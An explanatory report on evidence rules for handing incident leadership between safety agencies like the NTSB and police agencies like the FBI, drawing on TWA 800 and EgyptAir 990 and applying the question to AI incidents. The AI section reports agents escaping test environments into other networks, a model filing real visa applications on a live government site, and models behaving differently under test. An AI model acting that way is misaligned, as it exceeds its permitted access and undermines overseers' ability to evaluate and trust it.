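# Evidence rules for transferring leadership of an incident from safety agencies to security agencies, and back

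## Why the suspected cause of an incident decides who leads it

When an aircraft crashes or a train derails, more than one government agency usually has a legal claim to investigate, so the law has to settle which one leads. In the United States, the default for transport accidents is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that determines why accidents happen and recommends changes. The NTSB leads only while the event looks like an accident. If it turns out to be a criminal act, local police or the FBI take over the lead, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. A handoff rule specifies when a safety agency must give up the lead, to whom, and on what evidence.

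Governments have begun to need such a rule for artificial intelligence. During 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision) broke out of test environments and into other companies' networks, including that of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recounts several such cases. An investigator has to find out whether a person sent the agent, and may have to start work long before anyone knows.

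### What it means to lead

A safety investigation is an inquiry into why something happened, meant to prevent a repeat and not to assign guilt. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, makes prevention the "sole objective" in *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), the international standard for air crash inquiries, better known as Annex 13. A criminal investigation is an inquiry into whether someone committed an offence, meant to support a prosecution.

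The lead agency directs an investigation or response and settles conflicts among the agencies taking part. Investigative priority is the narrower right to go first with evidence, sites and witnesses when several agencies investigate the same event. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the NTSB's priority gives it first access to wreckage, the first right to interview witnesses, and sole authority over when and how anyone tests the evidence. Other federal agencies may still investigate the same crash, but they should coordinate with the NTSB's investigator, and they have no part in its finding of probable cause.

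Stopping the harm is a separate job. The NTSB does not act as a first responder: its investigators join the emergency command at the site, say what they need preserved, and collect evidence in a way that does not interfere with the rescue. The White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), a presidential directive, draws a similar line for serious computer incidents. The FBI leads on "threat response", which includes collecting evidence and working out who was responsible. The Department of Homeland Security leads on "asset response", which means helping the victim to close the hole, limit the damage and recover. (The Trump administration planned to review the directive alongside a new cyber strategy, PYMNTS reported.)

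A rule can therefore move an investigation from one agency to another without changing who handles containment. But the two jobs interfere with each other. Wiping and reinstalling a compromised server is a quick way to end an intrusion, but it erases much of the evidence investigators need.

### Why the two inquiries collide

Suppose a small airliner crashes and searchers recover a broken bolt from the tail. Safety investigators want to cut the bolt in half and examine the cross-section under a microscope. If metal fatigue broke it, hundreds of other aircraft may have the same weakness, and their operators need to know this week. The police also have good reason to want the bolt left as it is. If someone sawed part of the way through it, it is the main exhibit in a murder trial, and the defence will want its own expert to examine the surface that the safety laboratory would have destroyed.

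Under the Crown Prosecution Service's 2020 *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain's air, marine and rail accident branches, whoever holds the evidence gives notice before any destructive test, hears objections, and tries to agree with the other side on what the test will be, who will attend and who will record it. To prevent indefinite delay, the air branch may start testing if nobody has made representations within two weeks. For disputes over custody, ICAO suggests that an official of the judicial authority travel with the wreckage and watch the examination. This protects the chain of custody, the unbroken record of who has held an item since its discovery, without which a court may doubt that the exhibit is what the prosecutor claims. It does not prevent the loss of evidence when a laboratory cuts up a part, such as a bolt, to test it.

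Safety and criminal inquiries differ over what to publish, as well as over physical evidence. According to the NTSB's *Media Resources*, the agency publishes a preliminary report roughly a month after an accident, with facts and no analysis. The full inquiry usually takes 12 to 24 months. For accidents that draw heavy public attention, ICAO recommends releasing facts within the first days and a written preliminary report within thirty days. A detective has good reason to withhold the same facts, since a suspect who learns what the police have found can change his story to fit. The British agreement favors publication. Prosecutors who are considering a case see the finished safety report seven days early and may comment on the timing, but the accident branch need not change the publication date.

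With about 400 employees, the NTSB cannot keep an expert on every engine and signalling system, so it brings in manufacturers and other organisations that can supply the expertise. The NTSB's *The Party System* sets out the arrangement. The organisations' specialists help to gather facts and check the factual reports for accuracy, and those reports then go into a public file. The agency excludes anyone in a legal or litigation role and keeps the companies out of the analysis. This arrangement works well for finding a design flaw, but in a criminal inquiry it would mean inviting a possible suspect's employer, or a possible defendant, to help examine the evidence.

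The sharpest conflict is over witnesses. A mechanic who skipped an inspection step can help a safety investigator more than anyone else if he admits it, but a lawyer would tell him to admit nothing. Safety agencies therefore promise witnesses protection. British accident branches may not disclose a witness's statement without a court order, and the High Court has called it "almost inconceivable" that it would make one, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' guide for coroners, *Investigations involving the AIBs* (2026). ICAO justifies such protections on the grounds that people will stop talking openly to investigators if their statements are used for other purposes.

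There is some evidence that pilots will withhold safety information when police seek it. FlightGlobal reported a lawyer, Tim Brymer, recalling a New Zealand case in which police wanted quick access to a cockpit voice recorder. The international pilots' federation advised the pilots in the accident to stay silent, and local crews agreed to stop voice communication if the police got the recording. The case shows that pilots across a whole area were ready to withhold safety information over a single police request, though it does not show how often this happens. Such requests may also have become more common. Researchers quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation counted 27 cases over 43 years in which aviation professionals faced criminal charges after an accident, and more than 28 in the decade before they wrote.

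Safety and criminal investigations can avoid a handoff by running in parallel. Britain does this under the 2020 agreement, though the safety investigation may sometimes take precedence. Someone must still settle disagreements. On Britain's railways, if talks fail, the chief inspector of the rail accident branch decides what best serves the public interest. American law instead sets priority by the suspected cause. Under the United States Code (2017), the NTSB gives up priority to the FBI when circumstances reasonably indicate that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident.

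Choosing the lead agency by suspected cause makes sense because different causes create different urgent dangers. A failed part endangers every other machine that has the same part, and the fastest remedy is to tell people. But if someone caused the incident deliberately, that person may flee, destroy evidence or strike again, and can read any preliminary report that is published. The weakness of this approach is that the investigation exists to find the cause, so a handoff rule has to act on an early guess, which then determines who investigates and by what methods.

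### Three ways an AI incident can begin

With aircraft, the guess is mostly between accident and crime, but AI adds another possibility. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to match invoices with payments, and the agent starts copying customer files to an outside server.

- It may be an attack, an incident that a person, group or state brought about on purpose, including by directing or tampering with an AI system. A thief hid an instruction in an invoice, and the agent followed it.
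- It may be an accident, an ordinary error or breakdown with no hostile intent behind it. An engineer typed the wrong backup address.
- It may be autonomous misbehaviour, harmful conduct by an AI system that nobody directed or intended. The agent ran short of storage, found an open server elsewhere and began using it.

The last of these has now happened. In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. The case is also hard to categorize, because it began with an accidental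 failure of the practice form, but the model's search for the real form was not an accident.

Official categories do not yet follow these lines. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposes two groups: attacks on an AI system, and harm from an AI system's misuse or malfunction. The second group includes both a state using a commercial model to run hacking operations and a model that makes things up. This grouping may suit engineers planning a technical response, but it is little help in deciding whether to call the police, because only the hacking case involves someone who meant harm.

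At the bank, all three stories look the same on the first morning because in each one, files went to an address that nobody recognises. Telling them apart requires the text of the invoice, the settings history, and the log of what the agent read and did before it started copying. Different companies may hold these records, and the AI developer may hold the most revealing one and may also be at fault. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts. According to GovAI, the public has learned of recent cases only from independent researchers, AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators, and current reporting regimes do not reliably ensure an independent investigation.

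Investigators also cannot count on finding the cause by running the agent again. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that models may operate differently in test environments than in use. Perfect behaviour in the laboratory therefore does not rule out the agent as the cause or prove that an outsider was steering it during the incident.

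AI also has no settled agency to lead an incident at the start. In transport, the safety board leads until something displaces it. Under the 2016 cyber directive, the FBI leads the investigative side from the outset, because serious cyber incidents "will often involve at least the possibility of a nation-state actor". There is no separate safety inquiry for it to displace. Members of Congress have proposed bodies that might take this role for AI. Johnson (2026) reported in September, in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, that Senator Ed Markey's bill would create a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks. A bipartisan bill two months later would set up a joint cyber and AI review board, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*. Hoefer notes that the White House has given a senior defence official,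 Emil Michael, the job of designing the process by which AI companies report incidents to the government. A handoff rule for AI would have to name the first lead agency before setting out when that agency steps aside.

### Five choices in any handoff rule

Whoever writes the rule, for aircraft or for AI, has to make the same five decisions.

1. Which facts count. The trigger is the finding that obliges or permits one agency to hand the lead to another. At the bank, an instruction planted in an invoice points to a person. An unfamiliar server address points nowhere in particular. Autonomous misbehaviour is the awkward case, since it may look exactly like a crime and have no criminal behind it.

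2. How strong the evidence must be. The standard of proof sets how strongly the evidence must support a finding before it has legal effect. With a low standard, police will sometimes take over what proves to be a software fault, and engineers will stop talking for no good reason. With a high one, an intruder may have days to cover his tracks while the safety agency holds interviews.

3. Who decides. Every candidate has a stake. A safety agency may be slow to give up its own inquiry and a police force quick to see a crime. The AI developer has perhaps the strongest interest of all, because being the victim of an attack is much less embarrassing than having built a model that misbehaves.

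4. What the transfer changes. A transfer is the formal passing of the lead from a safety agency to a police, intelligence or defence agency. It can carry the whole inquiry with it, or only the right to go first while the safety work continues. The difference is a practical one. In March 2026 ICAO tightened its standards after finding that states had sometimes ended safety investigations or transferred them entirely to other organisations, so that final reports came late or never. A rule can also separate warning from transfer: under Annex 13 an investigator who merely suspects unlawful interference must see that the security authorities hear of it at once, and that duty does not by itself move the lead.

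5. How the lead comes back. A reversal is the formal return of the lead to the safety agency when the evidence no longer supports the transfer. By then witnesses may have hired lawyers and companies may have deleted old logs, so a rule that allows for reversal also has to protect the safety inquiry's evidence in the meantime.

The standard of proof for a transfer should depend on what the transfer changes and how easily it can be reversed. A government can tolerate a low standard if only investigative priority moves and the safety agency can easily regain the lead when suspicion fades. If the transfer permanently ends the safety inquiry, a low standard is dangerous, because a mistaken suspicion in the first week could prevent anyone from ever finding out what went wrong.

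## The US rule for transport accidents: when the safety board gives way to the FBI

The American handoff rule is set out in three paragraphs of 49 U.S.C. 1131(a)(2). Paragraph (A) gives the NTSB investigative priority by default. Paragraph (C) requires it to protect evidence once a federal law enforcement agency suspects a crime, and paragraph (B) requires it to give up priority to the FBI once the Attorney General makes a formal finding. Congress added (B) and (C) in November 2000, four years after the explosion of TWA Flight 800 led to a dispute between the two agencies over who was in charge.

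### The default and its limits

The Board has priority by default, without having to prove anything. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code gives its investigations priority over those of any other federal agency for aircraft, railroad and pipeline accidents, for the highway crashes it chooses to investigate, and for other transport accidents it considers catastrophic, recurring or otherwise within its purpose. *An Introduction to the NTSB* (Kontanis, 2022) describes a working assumption that an aviation crash is an accident unless evidence indicates an intentional act.

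Other federal agencies keep their own powers to investigate and to question witnesses directly. FBI agents can therefore open a case on the day of a crash without any transfer, but the Board's investigation takes priority. State and local police do not have to give way to the Board, because (A) gives it priority only over other parts of the federal government. In 2024 Congress clarified that, in road accidents, the Board investigates alongside the state, and both must have timely access to the information they need, including for the state's criminal work.

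Major marine casualties are not on the list. The NTSB shares these investigations with the Coast Guard under joint regulations, and in 1999 it asked Congress for the same priority in marine accidents that it had in others. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* (2002), the record of a July 1999 hearing, includes a complaint from the board's chairman, Jim Hall, about a recent case. That May, a converted wartime amphibious craft had sunk on Lake Hamilton in Arkansas, killing thirteen people. The Coast Guard, which had inspected the vessel, insisted on keeping the wreckage.

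The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure did not think the change was needed. Its report on the bill, *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments Act of 1999* (1999), urged the two agencies to agree on a "bright-line test" for when the Board would lead. If someone bombs a ferry, the Board may have no statutory priority to give up, so paragraph (B) does not settle whether the FBI or the Coast Guard has priority.

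### When someone suspects a crime

In the earlier example of the small airliner with the broken tail bolt, an FBI field office learns two days after the crash that a passenger's business partner had recently insured the passenger's life for a large sum. That is a reason to examine the bolt closely, but it is not a finding.

Under paragraph (C), when a federal law enforcement agency tells the Board it suspects that an intentional criminal act may have caused an accident, the Board must consult the agency and do what is necessary to preserve evidence of the crime. In effect, the agency serves a preservation notice, which warns whoever holds the evidence that prosecutors may need it and that it must be kept intact. The Board still leads the investigation, but it might photograph the fracture before touching it, delay cutting the bolt, or let an FBI metallurgist watch.

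The agency needs only suspicion, and the statute does not require it to give reasons or get the Attorney General's approval. This low standard is tolerable because a mistaken suspicion inconveniences the Board but does not take away its lead. Delay can still be dangerous if the bolt failed from fatigue, and paragraph (C) has no equivalent of the two-week limit in the British agreement.

Only federal law enforcement agencies can invoke the duty in (C), although the House's draft would have let any law enforcement agency do so. A sheriff's detective who finds a hacksaw in the hangar therefore has to persuade the FBI or another federal agency to send the notice. The duty also doesn't cover the catch-all category of other transport accidents, even though the Board has priority there.

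### What the Attorney General has to find

A few days later the laboratory finds what look like saw marks on the bolt. Paragraph (B) applies if the Attorney General consults the Board's chair, decides that the circumstances "reasonably indicate" that the accident "may have been" the result of an "intentional criminal act", and notifies the Board. The Board then "shall relinquish" priority to the FBI.

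The standard of proof is low. A reasonable indication means that specific facts suggest that something may be so, without showing that it probably is. Congress lowered the standard further by writing "may have been". The Attorney General does not have to conclude that anyone committed a crime or name a suspect, and the engineers may still think fatigue is the more likely explanation. Saw marks would almost certainly meet the standard, but an anonymous call claiming responsibility probably would not if nothing about the wreckage or the flight supported it.

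The suspected crime must also be a cause of the accident. An airline that shreds its maintenance records after a crash may have committed a crime, but the shredding did not cause the crash, so the Board keeps its priority while prosecutors pursue the airline.

The word "intentional" excludes negligence. If a mechanic carelessly left the bolt loose, the Board's investigation would still take priority, even if a prosecutor charged him. The rule is harder to apply to a mechanic who knowingly signed for an inspection he never carried out. Read literally, "intentional criminal act" could cover him, because he acted on purpose and the false signature may be a crime, even though he never wanted the aircraft to crash.

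The committees seem to have meant something narrower. The Senate report on the bill, the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments* (2000), refers to "intentional acts of destruction", and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote of cases in which nobody could rule out "intentional destruction". Neither phrase appears in (B). A rule for AI incidents would raise the same question if a developer knowingly skipped a required safety test and then lost control of its model.

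The decision belongs to the Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department, which includes the FBI. The Attorney General must consult the Board's chair before acting, but the chair has no veto. Representative Duncan of Tennessee, who presented the bill to the House, described a looser procedure in which the FBI itself notifies the Board, according to the Congressional Record's *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments Act of 1999* (1999). Under the stricter enacted text, an FBI agent who wants the case has to persuade the Attorney General.

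That gives some protection against an overeager field office, but much less against a Justice Department that has already made up its mind. In the same debate, Representative James Oberstar objected to letting the Coast Guard decide for itself whether it had a conflict of interest. His objection applies only loosely to (B), because the Coast Guard was investigating a vessel it had inspected, and the Attorney General would not normally be in that position. But (B) still lets the head of one of the two rival organisations decide which of them takes priority.

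The word "shall" requires the Board to give up the lead once the Attorney General decides that it should. The Board cannot demand proof or more time for laboratory work. The Attorney General has no duty to make that decision, and (B) sets no deadline for it. Even when the evidence of sabotage is strong, the Justice Department may leave the Board in the lead and run its own inquiry alongside.

### What moves and what stays

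A transfer under (B) changes only which agency has investigative priority. The Board keeps its authority to investigate, so its engineers can still work toward a probable cause while FBI agents look for the person responsible. Congress protected this authority partly through the 2000 amendments, which define "accident" to include damage to a vehicle that someone caused on purpose, so a bombed airliner stays within the Board's jurisdiction.

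Oberstar assured the House that giving up priority over the scene would not interfere with the Board's inquiry "in any way", and the House committee was just as firm in its report. Legislators expected this, but the statute does less to ensure it. If the FBI has first claim on a piece of evidence, such as a bolt, the Board can do little with its authority to study it until the FBI releases it.

Sharing information raises a similar problem. The committee wanted the Board to have "full and immediate access" to all information from a parallel federal inquiry, but the statute requires agencies to exchange "appropriate information" in a timely manner. An official who thinks that sharing a witness's name would be inappropriate therefore has an argument for withholding it.

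The NTSB's regulation, 49 CFR 831.5, does not clear this up. In FindLaw's copy, current to January 2025, the Board has priority over other federal investigations except as (B) and (C) provide. The regulation then lists the rights that go with leading, including first access to the wreckage and exclusive authority over testing. The exception for suspected crimes appears only in the sentence about priority, so a lawyer could argue that the Board keeps control of testing even after a transfer. The more sensible reading is that these rights follow the priority they belong to. But the regulation does not list which of them the FBI acquires, and the two agencies would need to know that if they disagreed about cutting the bolt.

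Congress also provided no procedure for returning the lead to the Board. Paragraph (B) requires no one to review the original finding, and it sets no standard or deadline for the return of priority. If a second laboratory traced the saw marks to the equipment that hauled the tail out of the water, the Attorney General could presumably withdraw the finding. The FBI could also close its case, which may leave the Board as the only federal investigator. The Board never has to stop its own inquiry, but until one of those things happens, it has to work around an FBI priority that the evidence no longer supports.

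### How Congress arrived at the wording

Before 2000 the statute gave the NTSB priority over other federal investigations, with no exception for crime. The NTSB and the FBI had a separate 1977 agreement on accident investigations. When the FBI took charge of the TWA 800 inquiry, its legal authority to do so was therefore uncertain. Senator Charles Grassley told a hearing in May 1999 that there was "much doubt" about whether the FBI had statutory authority to lead (Senate Committee on the Judiciary, *Administrative Oversight of the Investigation of TWA Flight 800*, 2000).

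According to the House committee, the NTSB asked Congress to confirm the Board's priority over every accident in its jurisdiction, including cases of deliberate destruction. Hall told senators in July that criminal inquiries increasingly accompanied the Board's own, for example after the ValuJet 592 crash, a cargo crash in Miami and a pipeline accident in Washington state. He said the Board was willing to accommodate criminal investigators, but without a clear statutory rule each compromise would depend on "circumstances and personalities".

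The Board got the wider definition of "accident", but with an exception it had negotiated with the FBI. The House committee still wanted the Board to normally lead future airline investigations, and expected the change largely to confirm existing practice. The committee justified the exception by saying that the FBI already had explicit jurisdiction over crimes involving aircraft, and that investigators had to preserve evidence from the start for a possible prosecution.

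Jurisdiction helps explain why priority goes to the FBI rather than, say, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms, which also investigates explosions. It is a weaker explanation for trains and pipelines, which fall under the same rule. Preserving evidence is a weak reason for a transfer, because (C) already protects evidence without one. A stronger reason is the need to catch the saboteur, which is the FBI's job.

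In its August 2000 report, the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation was more worried about criminal inquiries and lawsuits delaying the Board's work. Court orders had stopped the NTSB from testing critical components, and investigators had been unable to interview transport operators. The committee cited ValuJet, the crash of a Fine Air DC-8 and a grade-crossing accident in Indiana as cases in which criminal investigations had affected the Board's own. It wanted the Board to find causes and issue recommendations promptly, while continuing to make room for criminal investigators.

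The bill became law on November 1, 2000, as the *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments Act of 2000* (U.S. Congress, 2000). It addresses only part of the Senate's complaint. The law makes the Board's priority clearer when the Attorney General has made no finding, but a judge can still issue an order, and a pilot can still refuse to talk on her lawyer's advice. The same delays could happen again under the present statute.

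### The agreement between the two agencies

The statute leaves out much of what people need to know at a crash site, such as whom to call, who guards the wreckage, and how to settle disputes. Such details belong in an agreement between the agencies. The 2000 act gave the NTSB and the FBI one year to revise their 1977 agreement, which put the deadline less than two months after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

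In December 2003 Congress again ordered a revision, set another one-year deadline, and this time required that a committee in each house receive a copy. The 2003 law also amended the section on help for the families of crash victims, and Congress wanted the agreement to reflect that change, so the second order does not prove that the agencies had missed the first deadline.

Neither the 1977 agreement nor a revised version appears to be publicly available, and it is unclear whether the agencies ever signed a revision. In August 2005 the NTSB ran a five-day course with the FBI's evidence response teams. The course outline, on an archived NTSB page, lists "MOUs" (memoranda of understanding) and "Accident vs. crime", which suggests that some written agreement was in use, but it doesn't include the terms. An airline or state police force that wants to know in advance how a handover would work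 has only the statute and a regulation with little detail to consult.

### The rule in use

The FBI led the investigation of the four airliners hijacked on September 11, 2001. The NTSB gave technical help, including work on the flight recorders, and published no probable-cause reports, although (B) would have allowed it to continue a separate inquiry. The attacks show little about how the rule works when the cause is in doubt, because it was soon obvious that the crashes were deliberate.

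Later descriptions from both agencies suggest that a transfer shrinks the Board's role more than the statute requires. Kontanis lists a formal process for transferring an investigation to the FBI, and says that the NTSB provides expertise to the criminal investigation when law enforcement leads. In *Criminal Aviation Investigations*, an FBI brochure for victims' families, the FBI leads after a "criminal aviation disaster" and the NTSB is one of several organisations it may ask for support. Neither description includes a safety inquiry that continues alongside the criminal one. This may be partly because the FBI is much larger than the NTSB. By Kontanis's figures, it had about 35,000 employees in 2022, more than eighty times as many as the NTSB.

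A criminal finding also changes which agency deals with the families. After an ordinary airline crash with deaths, the NTSB coordinates federal help for relatives and tells them about the investigation. If the crash is found to be criminal, a 2004 federal plan makes the FBI the coordinator. The FBI's victim assistance office holds briefings at least once a day, and the FBI may need to keep some of the victims' belongings as evidence. Paragraph (B) mentions only investigative priority, but the change of lead also means that families deal with the FBI instead of the NTSB at almost every meeting.

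It is hard to establish how often attorneys general have used (B) or declined to use it. The statute requires the Attorney General to notify the Board of a finding, but not to publish it or report it to Congress, and a decision to make no finding may leave no public record. Without a public list of transfers and refusals, it is hard to judge whether the low standard of proof has led to many mistaken transfers or hardly any.

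## What went wrong when the cause was disputed

Shortly before Congress wrote the 2000 amendments, the FBI ran a sixteen-month inquiry into the crash of TWA Flight 800 without any formal finding that gave it the lead. Three other cases went wrong in different ways. In 1999, the US government nearly handed the EgyptAir 990 inquiry to the FBI on evidence that was still disputed. After a fertilizer explosion in West, Texas, in 2013, criminal investigators controlled the site while safety investigators waited to get in. In Oregon in 1984, health officials took about a year to learn that an outbreak of food poisoning was a crime.

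### TWA 800: the FBI leads without a transfer

On July 17, 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 bound for Paris, exploded off Long Island twelve minutes after take-off, killing all 230 people aboard. James Kallstrom, who ran the FBI's New York office, opened his command post that night. In *FIREBALL* (2016), he recalls the NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, telling him that a ten-man team would leave Washington the next day. The FBI soon had more than 500 agents on the case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Ends Probe of TWA Flight 800 Crash* (1997). John Goglia, who was on the NTSB's board at the time of the crash, wrote in AIN's *TWA 800... 10 years later* (2006) that the FBI had more people on Long Island than the NTSB had in the whole country, "so they took control".

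The FBI had good reasons to suspect an attack. The crew had sent no distress call, and witnesses described flare-like objects rising toward the aircraft. Ramzi Yousef was on trial in Manhattan for plotting to blow up twelve American airliners. Two days after the crash, missile analysts from the Defense Intelligence Agency joined the FBI's interviews and reported that many of the descriptions fitted a shoulder-launched missile. Lewis Schiliro, Kallstrom's successor, gave this account to the Senate Judiciary Committee in May 1999. Under the later statute, an Attorney General could probably have found a reasonable indication of crime within the first week.

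That procedure did not yet exist. The FBI relied instead on a 1973 agreement with the Board, under which a criminal investigation would run "concurrently and in coordination with" the safety investigation. In practice, the FBI controlled the hangar at Calverton, Long Island, where the wreckage went, which gave it control over much of the Board's work.

The Board and the FBI clashed early over photographs. Michael Marx, who headed the Board's materials laboratory, told the senators that at first only an FBI photographer could take pictures for him, and that the ones he requested in October 1996 never arrived. His colleague Frank Zakar handed in several rolls of film, including views of the whole hangar that his managers wanted, and never got them back. Schiliro said the FBI had to keep the negatives in case a prosecutor needed them at trial. He later agreed that this was no reason to withhold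 the prints.

Zakar also wanted to know which parts of the aircraft had gone to the FBI's laboratory in Washington. Agents refused to give him a list, but offered to read the items aloud while he wrote them down. Henry Hughes, another NTSB investigator, said the parties to the inquiry had spent months asking for a log of everything sent out for testing, and never got one.

Hughes, a former police officer, described poor handling of evidence, although the usual argument for putting police in charge is that they know how to protect it. He said victims' clothing was put in a refrigerated truck that ran out of diesel, and the clothing grew mould and lost its value as evidence. Seat covers were mixed together in a dumpster. He also saw an FBI agent trying to hammer a piece of wreckage flat. Schiliro conceded that there may have been mistakes in handling more than a million pieces, but said agents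 had made every attempt to maintain a chain of custody.

The most revealing dispute was inside the FBI. In August, its chemists found traces of explosives on the wreckage three times. William Tobin, the FBI's chief metallurgist, examined the metal around the traces and saw no blast damage. He told Kallstrom it was like finding residue inside a cardboard box whose sides had not bulged. By Tobin's account, Kallstrom insisted it was a bomb, and Tobin warned he would not support a public announcement saying so.

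The FBI made no such announcement. On August 23 and again on August 30, 1996, it disclosed the traces and said it could not conclude that a bomb had brought down the aircraft. In September the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported that police had used the same aircraft in June to train a bomb-sniffing dog, which probably explained the traces. Kerr (1999), in *FBI Laboratory Support in TWA 800*, cites the FBI's August statements as proof of a careful process. Donald Kerr ran the FBI's laboratory by 1999, but he had joined only in October 1997.

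Tobin estimated that by mid-September the FBI's bomb technicians and metallurgists agreed with the NTSB that the wreckage showed no bomb or missile damage. The FBI continued its investigation for another fourteen months. That gap is less significant than it may seem, because much of the aircraft was still on the seabed in September. In 1997 the Board itself still listed a small explosive charge and a nearby missile explosion among six possible scenarios. According to Tobin, the Board had to keep other possibilities open because nobody had yet found what ignited the fuel.

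### The ATF report

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), then part of the Treasury Department, had sent its own specialists to Calverton. On December 23, 1996, three of its fire investigators briefed Andrew Vita, a senior ATF official. On January 20 they signed a report concluding that fuel vapour had exploded in the center wing tank and that there was no evidence of a high explosive. They had not found the source of the spark, but by elimination they suspected a fuel-level probe.

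Vita, a former designer, worried that other 747s of the same age had the same flaw. He estimated in his handwritten notes that there were possibly 100 such planes in the United States. He wanted the report to go to both the FBI and the NTSB.

Congress's investigative arm, then called the General Accounting Office, reported in *FBI* (1999) that the ATF's New York chief took the report to Kallstrom on March 13, 1997. Kallstrom refused it, then reluctantly accepted it, and said he did not want the NTSB to have it. He also contacted Raymond Kelly, a longtime friend and the Treasury official who oversaw the ATF. Kelly ordered the ATF to deliver the report only to the FBI. He told investigators he had expected the FBI, as the lead agency, to pass it on.

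At the Senate hearing, Schiliro produced an unsigned letter from Kallstrom to Hall, dated March 17, 1997, that enclosed the report. Schiliro said that the FBI's file copies were never signed and that he had no doubt the signed original had been sent. But the NTSB's mail system had no record of the letter, and senior NTSB officials were certain they had never received the report from the FBI. GAO examined the unsigned page and found that it was an original prepared for signature. An FBI official acknowledged that someone might have filed it by mistake before Kallstrom signed it. Kallstrom and Schiliro still believed that the FBI had sent the report, but accepted that it might not have.

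The FBI most likely never sent the report to Hall. It is harder to say whether anyone intended that. Four days before the date on the draft letter forwarding it, Kallstrom had asked the ATF to keep the report from the Board, and the letter calls the report "unsolicited and premature". But drafting that letter would be odd if the FBI meant to hide the report.

Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the hearing, suggested the motive was that prosecutors might have to give the defence a government report blaming an accident if the FBI ever charged someone with bombing the aircraft. An internal memo that Kallstrom approved had raised a similar concern and called the report "reprehensible", according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Accused of Risking Safety in TWA 800 Case*.

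The Board knew of the danger even without the official ATF report. Its investigators had worked alongside the ATF's and knew their theory, and someone at the ATF had given the Board an unofficial copy. In December 1996, before the ATF had finished writing, the Board recommended design changes to reduce the risk of fuel tank explosions. But without the official report, the Board lacked a second federal agency's endorsement. GAO found that the Board could not cite an unofficial copy in public, and so could not use it to help persuade the FAA to make airlines act faster.

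The FBI left the agency responsible for preventing the next explosion without a useful document for at least eight months, for the sake of a prosecution with no suspect. The delay may not have changed much, since Goglia says the FAA acted only after several years, with airlines still objecting to the cost of refitting older aircraft.

The CIA studied the witness accounts and concluded in March 1997 that people had seen the burning aircraft breaking up, not a missile. According to GAO, the FBI did not give the Board that report either. Kallstrom and Schiliro said that the FBI decided what the Board received and when. They were wary of the Board's party system, under which Boeing and TWA took part in the inquiry.

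### How the FBI defended itself

In June 1997 the FBI told the victims' families that it had found no evidence of a crime, according to Democracy Now!'s *FBI* (1997). The FBI closed the case on November 18. By then agents had conducted more than 7,000 interviews and checked every boat recorded passing under three Long Island drawbridges in the three months before the crash. "We ran out of things to do," Kallstrom told reporters. The inquiry then became the NTSB's sole responsibility, Lopez (1997) reported. In August 2000 the NTSB determined that fuel vapor in the center wing tank had exploded, most likely ignited by a short circuit outside the tank.

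Schiliro's main argument was that if there was even a 10 percent chance that a terrorist with a missile was still at large beneath the flight path of one of the country's busiest airports, the FBI had to investigate hard and at once. Nobody in the government had data on what a missile does to a 747, so the absence of familiar blast damage could not rule out a missile.

He also pointed out how much the Board had gained from the FBI's help. The FBI found the hangar, installed the Board's telephones, and hired four scallop trawlers to rake the seabed through the winter after the divers stopped. It also pressed for the 92-foot reconstruction of the fuselage, which, by his account, many senior NTSB managers opposed.

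All this justifies a large and early criminal investigation. It is a much weaker reason for letting the FBI decide what safety investigators could photograph or read, because the FBI could have searched for a missile crew without holding Zakar's film.

People who were there disagree about how bad it was. Goglia thought the parallel investigations worked out "mostly to everyone's satisfaction". Tobin said that in 25 years of working with the NTSB he had seen nothing else like it. Hall blamed Kallstrom's strong personality and the weak personalities of the NTSB officials at the scene. Hughes, harsher about his own side, wrote that the NTSB's vice chairman, Robert Francis, never attended the daily progress meetings and "gave away the Safety Board's authority".

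These explanations all depend on who happened to be in charge on Long Island. Personality could matter so much because nobody had to make a formal decision about who led. A written transfer of leadership would have recorded its date, reason and author, so Hall could have asked in September 1996 whether the reason still held.

The delay was also hard on the families. José Cremades, whose teenage son died on the flight, told The Christian Science Monitor that he felt an odd relief when the FBI closed its case, because he finally knew that nobody had meant to kill the passengers (*TWA 800 Stirs New Concerns About Old Planes*).

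### EgyptAir 990: a transfer that stopped at the last moment

On October 31, 1999, a Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo dived into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people aboard. Because the plane crashed in international waters, Egypt was responsible for the investigation by default, but it delegated the work to the NTSB.

The flight recorders indicated that someone in the cockpit switched off the autopilot and put the aircraft into a dive while the captain was out of his seat and the relief first officer was at the controls. The captain hurried back and tried to pull up, and someone then cut the fuel to both engines.

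Two weeks after the crash, Hall said the Board was considering a handover to the FBI. Salon's *Decoding EgyptAir* (1999) reported that the Board was waiting only for a final analysis of the cockpit voice recording. The next day, the White House said it expected the transfer (Simeone, *Egypt Air Investigation Update*, 1999). Officials still had no set standard of proof for deciding whether to make it.

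Egypt objected that the Americans were rushing to judgement, and sent more experts to help interpret what the relief first officer had said in Arabic. According to the Middle East Forum (1999), an American think tank, President Clinton blocked the handover indefinitely, reportedly at the request of Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak.

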